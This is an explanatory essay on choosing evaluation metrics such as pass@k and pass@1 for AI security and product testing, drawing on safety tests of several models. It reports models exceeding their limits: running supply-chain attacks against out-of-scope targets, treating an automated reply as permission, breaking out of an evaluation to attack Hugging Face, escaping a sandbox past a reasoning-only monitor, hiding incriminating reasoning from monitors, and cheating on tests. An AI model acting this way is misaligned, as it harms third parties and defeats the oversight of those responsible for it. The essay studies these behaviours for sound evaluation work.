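A security analyst who can check the result would learn more from the second column than from the first. The single-attempt scores don't show that retrying nearly eliminates GPT-6 Astra's failures but leaves GPT-5.6 Sol failing on almost a third of the tasks.

A product team is in a similar position if its coding tool runs good tests on each attempt and shows the user only a version that passes. Anthropic advises product teams to use pass@k for tools where one success matters, but notes that the first try often matters most in coding.

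The right metric can also change as a product develops. Anthropic suggests that teams start with tasks their agent usually fails, to find out whether it can do them at all. At this stage, an occasional success is encouraging. Once the agent succeeds on most attempts, the same tasks can become a regression suite, a set of tests that the team keeps running to check that nothing has broken. The suite should have a pass rate close to 100%, so even an occasional failure is a reason to investigate.

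Assessors also switch metrics when they test a safeguard, because they need it to hold every time. In its tests with attackers who adapt to the model's answers, OpenAI counts the defence as a success over n attempts only if it holds against all n. But for prompt injection, OpenAI reports an average score per query, which is 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. If every query carried the same independent risk, a safeguard with that score would hold through 100 queries only 81% of the time.

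For some harms, the assessor may want pass@1 because there will be no second attempt. An intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm gets one try, which works 15% of the time with the 15% system. If defenders also detect and stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the success rate falls to 7.5%.

The same reasoning applies to a model that tries to sabotage its user's work, if the user will stop using it as soon as they catch it. OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra ordinary coding tasks along with a secret instruction to escape from its sandbox (the restricted environment it works in) and disable a monitoring program. The model sometimes got past a monitor that saw only its written reasoning, but never past one that saw everything it did. An assessor who counted all successful escapes, including those a monitor noticed, would overestimate this danger. However, a thousand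 copies of the model could each make a first attempt before anyone caught one, and the assessor would then need to know the chance that at least one succeeds.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Safety assessors and product evaluators both want to know how often an agent does something harmful without being asked. The assessor worries that the agent could start an attack with no human attacker involved, while the evaluator worries that a customer would be held responsible for what the agent did.

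Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI used a simulated security test to measure how often models carried out supply-chain attacks, in which somebody tampers with software that other people rely on, against targets outside the test's permitted scope. It published the results in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

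These are rates per run, like pass@1, except that a "success" here is a harm. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this activity, so the rate should be lower in the public product. The model may also have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which could bias the result in either direction. AISI thinks the model might attempt something similar outside a simulation.

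GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Seeing the model ask might have reassured a product evaluator, but in unattended use, asking helps only if the agent waits for a person to answer.

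OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models the other way round. It gave them difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A different metric wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both tests measure how often each model went out of bounds. The tests used different situations, and a model can improve in one while getting worse in another.

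OpenAI designed its test in response to an incident in July, when its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. A good result on a known kind of failure is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 everyday tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, for illustration, that the rates were one flag in 2,000 tasks for the newer model and one in 1,000 for the older one. A firm that ran 1,000 tasks would then have a 39% chance of at least one flag with the newer model and a 63% chance with the older one. Over a million tasks, it would expect 500 flags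 with the newer model and 1,000 with the older one.

Monitoring may explain some of the difference between the models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a monitor could miss some misbehaviour that it would have caught in the older model. Even if the improvement is real, a rate per task that reassures one customer can alarm somebody responsible for millions of tasks.

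The problem also occurs outside simulations. AISI disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber exercise of 122 runs with seven models.

### How developers and regulators count attempts

OpenAI's main cyber tests are scored generously. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model gets five attempts at each. A grader checks for 16 abilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. If any attempt achieves that last ability, the model gets full credit for the flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of different abilities it showed across all five attempts, divided by 16.

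Counting every ability demonstrated in any attempt is more generous than pass@5, which gives no credit for partial progress. If one attempt demonstrates four abilities and another demonstrates three different ones, the model scores 7/16, although neither attempt demonstrated all seven. This seems reasonable for scoring danger, because a real attacker could learn from both attempts, but it would be a strange way to score a product that has to finish the job by itself.

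GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which OpenAI presents as evidence of danger in the system card and as an achievement on the product page. The score doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI also suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, it scored 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the product page. The 39.0% seems to count only complete exploits, so it isn't directly comparable with the 100%.

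OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability specifies neither a success rate nor a number of attempts. A model meets the threshold if it "can" develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or "can" plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Demonstrations are natural evidence for such a threshold. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes exploits that took control of a computer through its browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded from these exploits and its other tests that the model meets the threshold.

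*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the security firm Irregular's tests of the model, reports that it left most medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier. The model still found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It would be too unreliable for a buyer who needed every challenge solved, but those few successes may be enough for an attacker.

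El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a "single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing." That is sensible advice for a firm deciding whether to trust an agent, but a safety assessor can't follow it, because a single working exploit proves that the model can produce one.

Safety assessors don't always use any-success scoring. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI gives models five attempts and reports the average success rate. AISI uses its charts of these results to compare models over time, and an average suits that purpose because, with only five attempts, it is less sensitive to one lucky run. When testing whether a model can finish a full simulated attack, AISI also reports how many attempts succeeded, so readers can calculate pass@k. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 similarly gives prompt-injection results at several attempt counts.

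The law leaves most of these choices to developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art," but El Filali and Bedar say it gives little guidance on what this means in practice. In the United States, the standards agency NIST asks developers in its voluntary risk framework to document their test sets and metrics but doesn't define what counts as enough testing. El Filali and Bedar think this restraint is sensible, because evaluation methods change fast and a detailed rule would soon be obsolete. However, a developer could meet a general duty to evaluate while using a metric that doesn't fit the risk.

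### Could developers just pick the flattering number?

If the right metric depends on the use, a developer could choose metrics to suit its own interests. The maker of the 15% system could advertise to customers that it finds flaws 96% of the time and tell a regulator that it has a 0.3% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Both statements are true but misleading, because each audience needs the figure given to the other.

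Requiring everyone to report the same metric wouldn't help much. The same system would look harmless under pass^3 and like an excellent product under pass@20. Pass@1 would be hard to manipulate, but a regulator who saw only a pass@1 score of 15% might not realise how dangerous the system is to someone facing a persistent attacker.

It is better to decide what the result will be used for, and to choose the metric and k, before running the test. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that researchers often measure attack success without first defining the "safety" they mean to measure. Similarly, a developer who chooses k after seeing the results can pick the question that happens to give the system a good score. Publishing the counts for each task, with the price of an attempt, would let readers check whether another metric or k changes the conclusion.

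It also matters whether the developer benefits from a high score or a low one. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI ran both the standard GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.40, and a version that doesn't refuse, which scored 0.35, and reported the higher result. This was the cautious choice, because OpenAI was claiming that the model is below its danger threshold of 0.60. The product page also reports the highest score across the settings for how much effort the model puts into each task, but there the practice is flattering because a high score helps sell the model.

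The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are. If a model has five effort settings with the same true score, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will be 1.7 points too high on average. That is small compared with most of the differences on the product page, but enough to change which model ranks higher in a close comparison with a rival whose developer tested only one setting.

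Changes in scoring can also make progress look faster than it is. OpenAI discloses that changes to its ExploitBench scoring and testing software after the GPT-5.6 Sol card slightly raised scores overall. Comparing the new model's score with the old card would therefore overstate the improvement, but comparing scores within the new card avoids the problem.

### Does counting any success exaggerate the risk?

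Another objection is that tests leave out some of the obstacles that make real attacks fail, so a score that needs only one success makes a system look more dangerous than it is. Zero Energy had a small network with no security team, no real users, and only some of Windows' standard protections. A deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

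Both models solved the simulation in every completed run, so their pass^k is as high as their pass@k, and the choice of metric can't have exaggerated the danger. The simulation itself might have, and AISI would have to build a more realistic one to find out.

Pass@k exaggerates the risk when k is larger than the number of attempts an attacker could really make. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 96% in 20. An assessor who reports pass@20 therefore has to explain why an attacker could realistically make 20 attempts.

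Any-success scoring also exaggerates the danger if some of the successes are not genuine. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. If the graders miss some of this cheating, extra attempts inflate pass@k, as they do with any faulty grader.

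Safety assessors can't discard every run in which the model cheated, because a real attacker has no rules to follow. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers left behind hasn't shown an ability that would help it attack a company. But breaking out of the test environment to get the answer does show the kind of ability the assessor is looking for. A product evaluator should mark a run with such a breakout as a failure, even if the answer is right.
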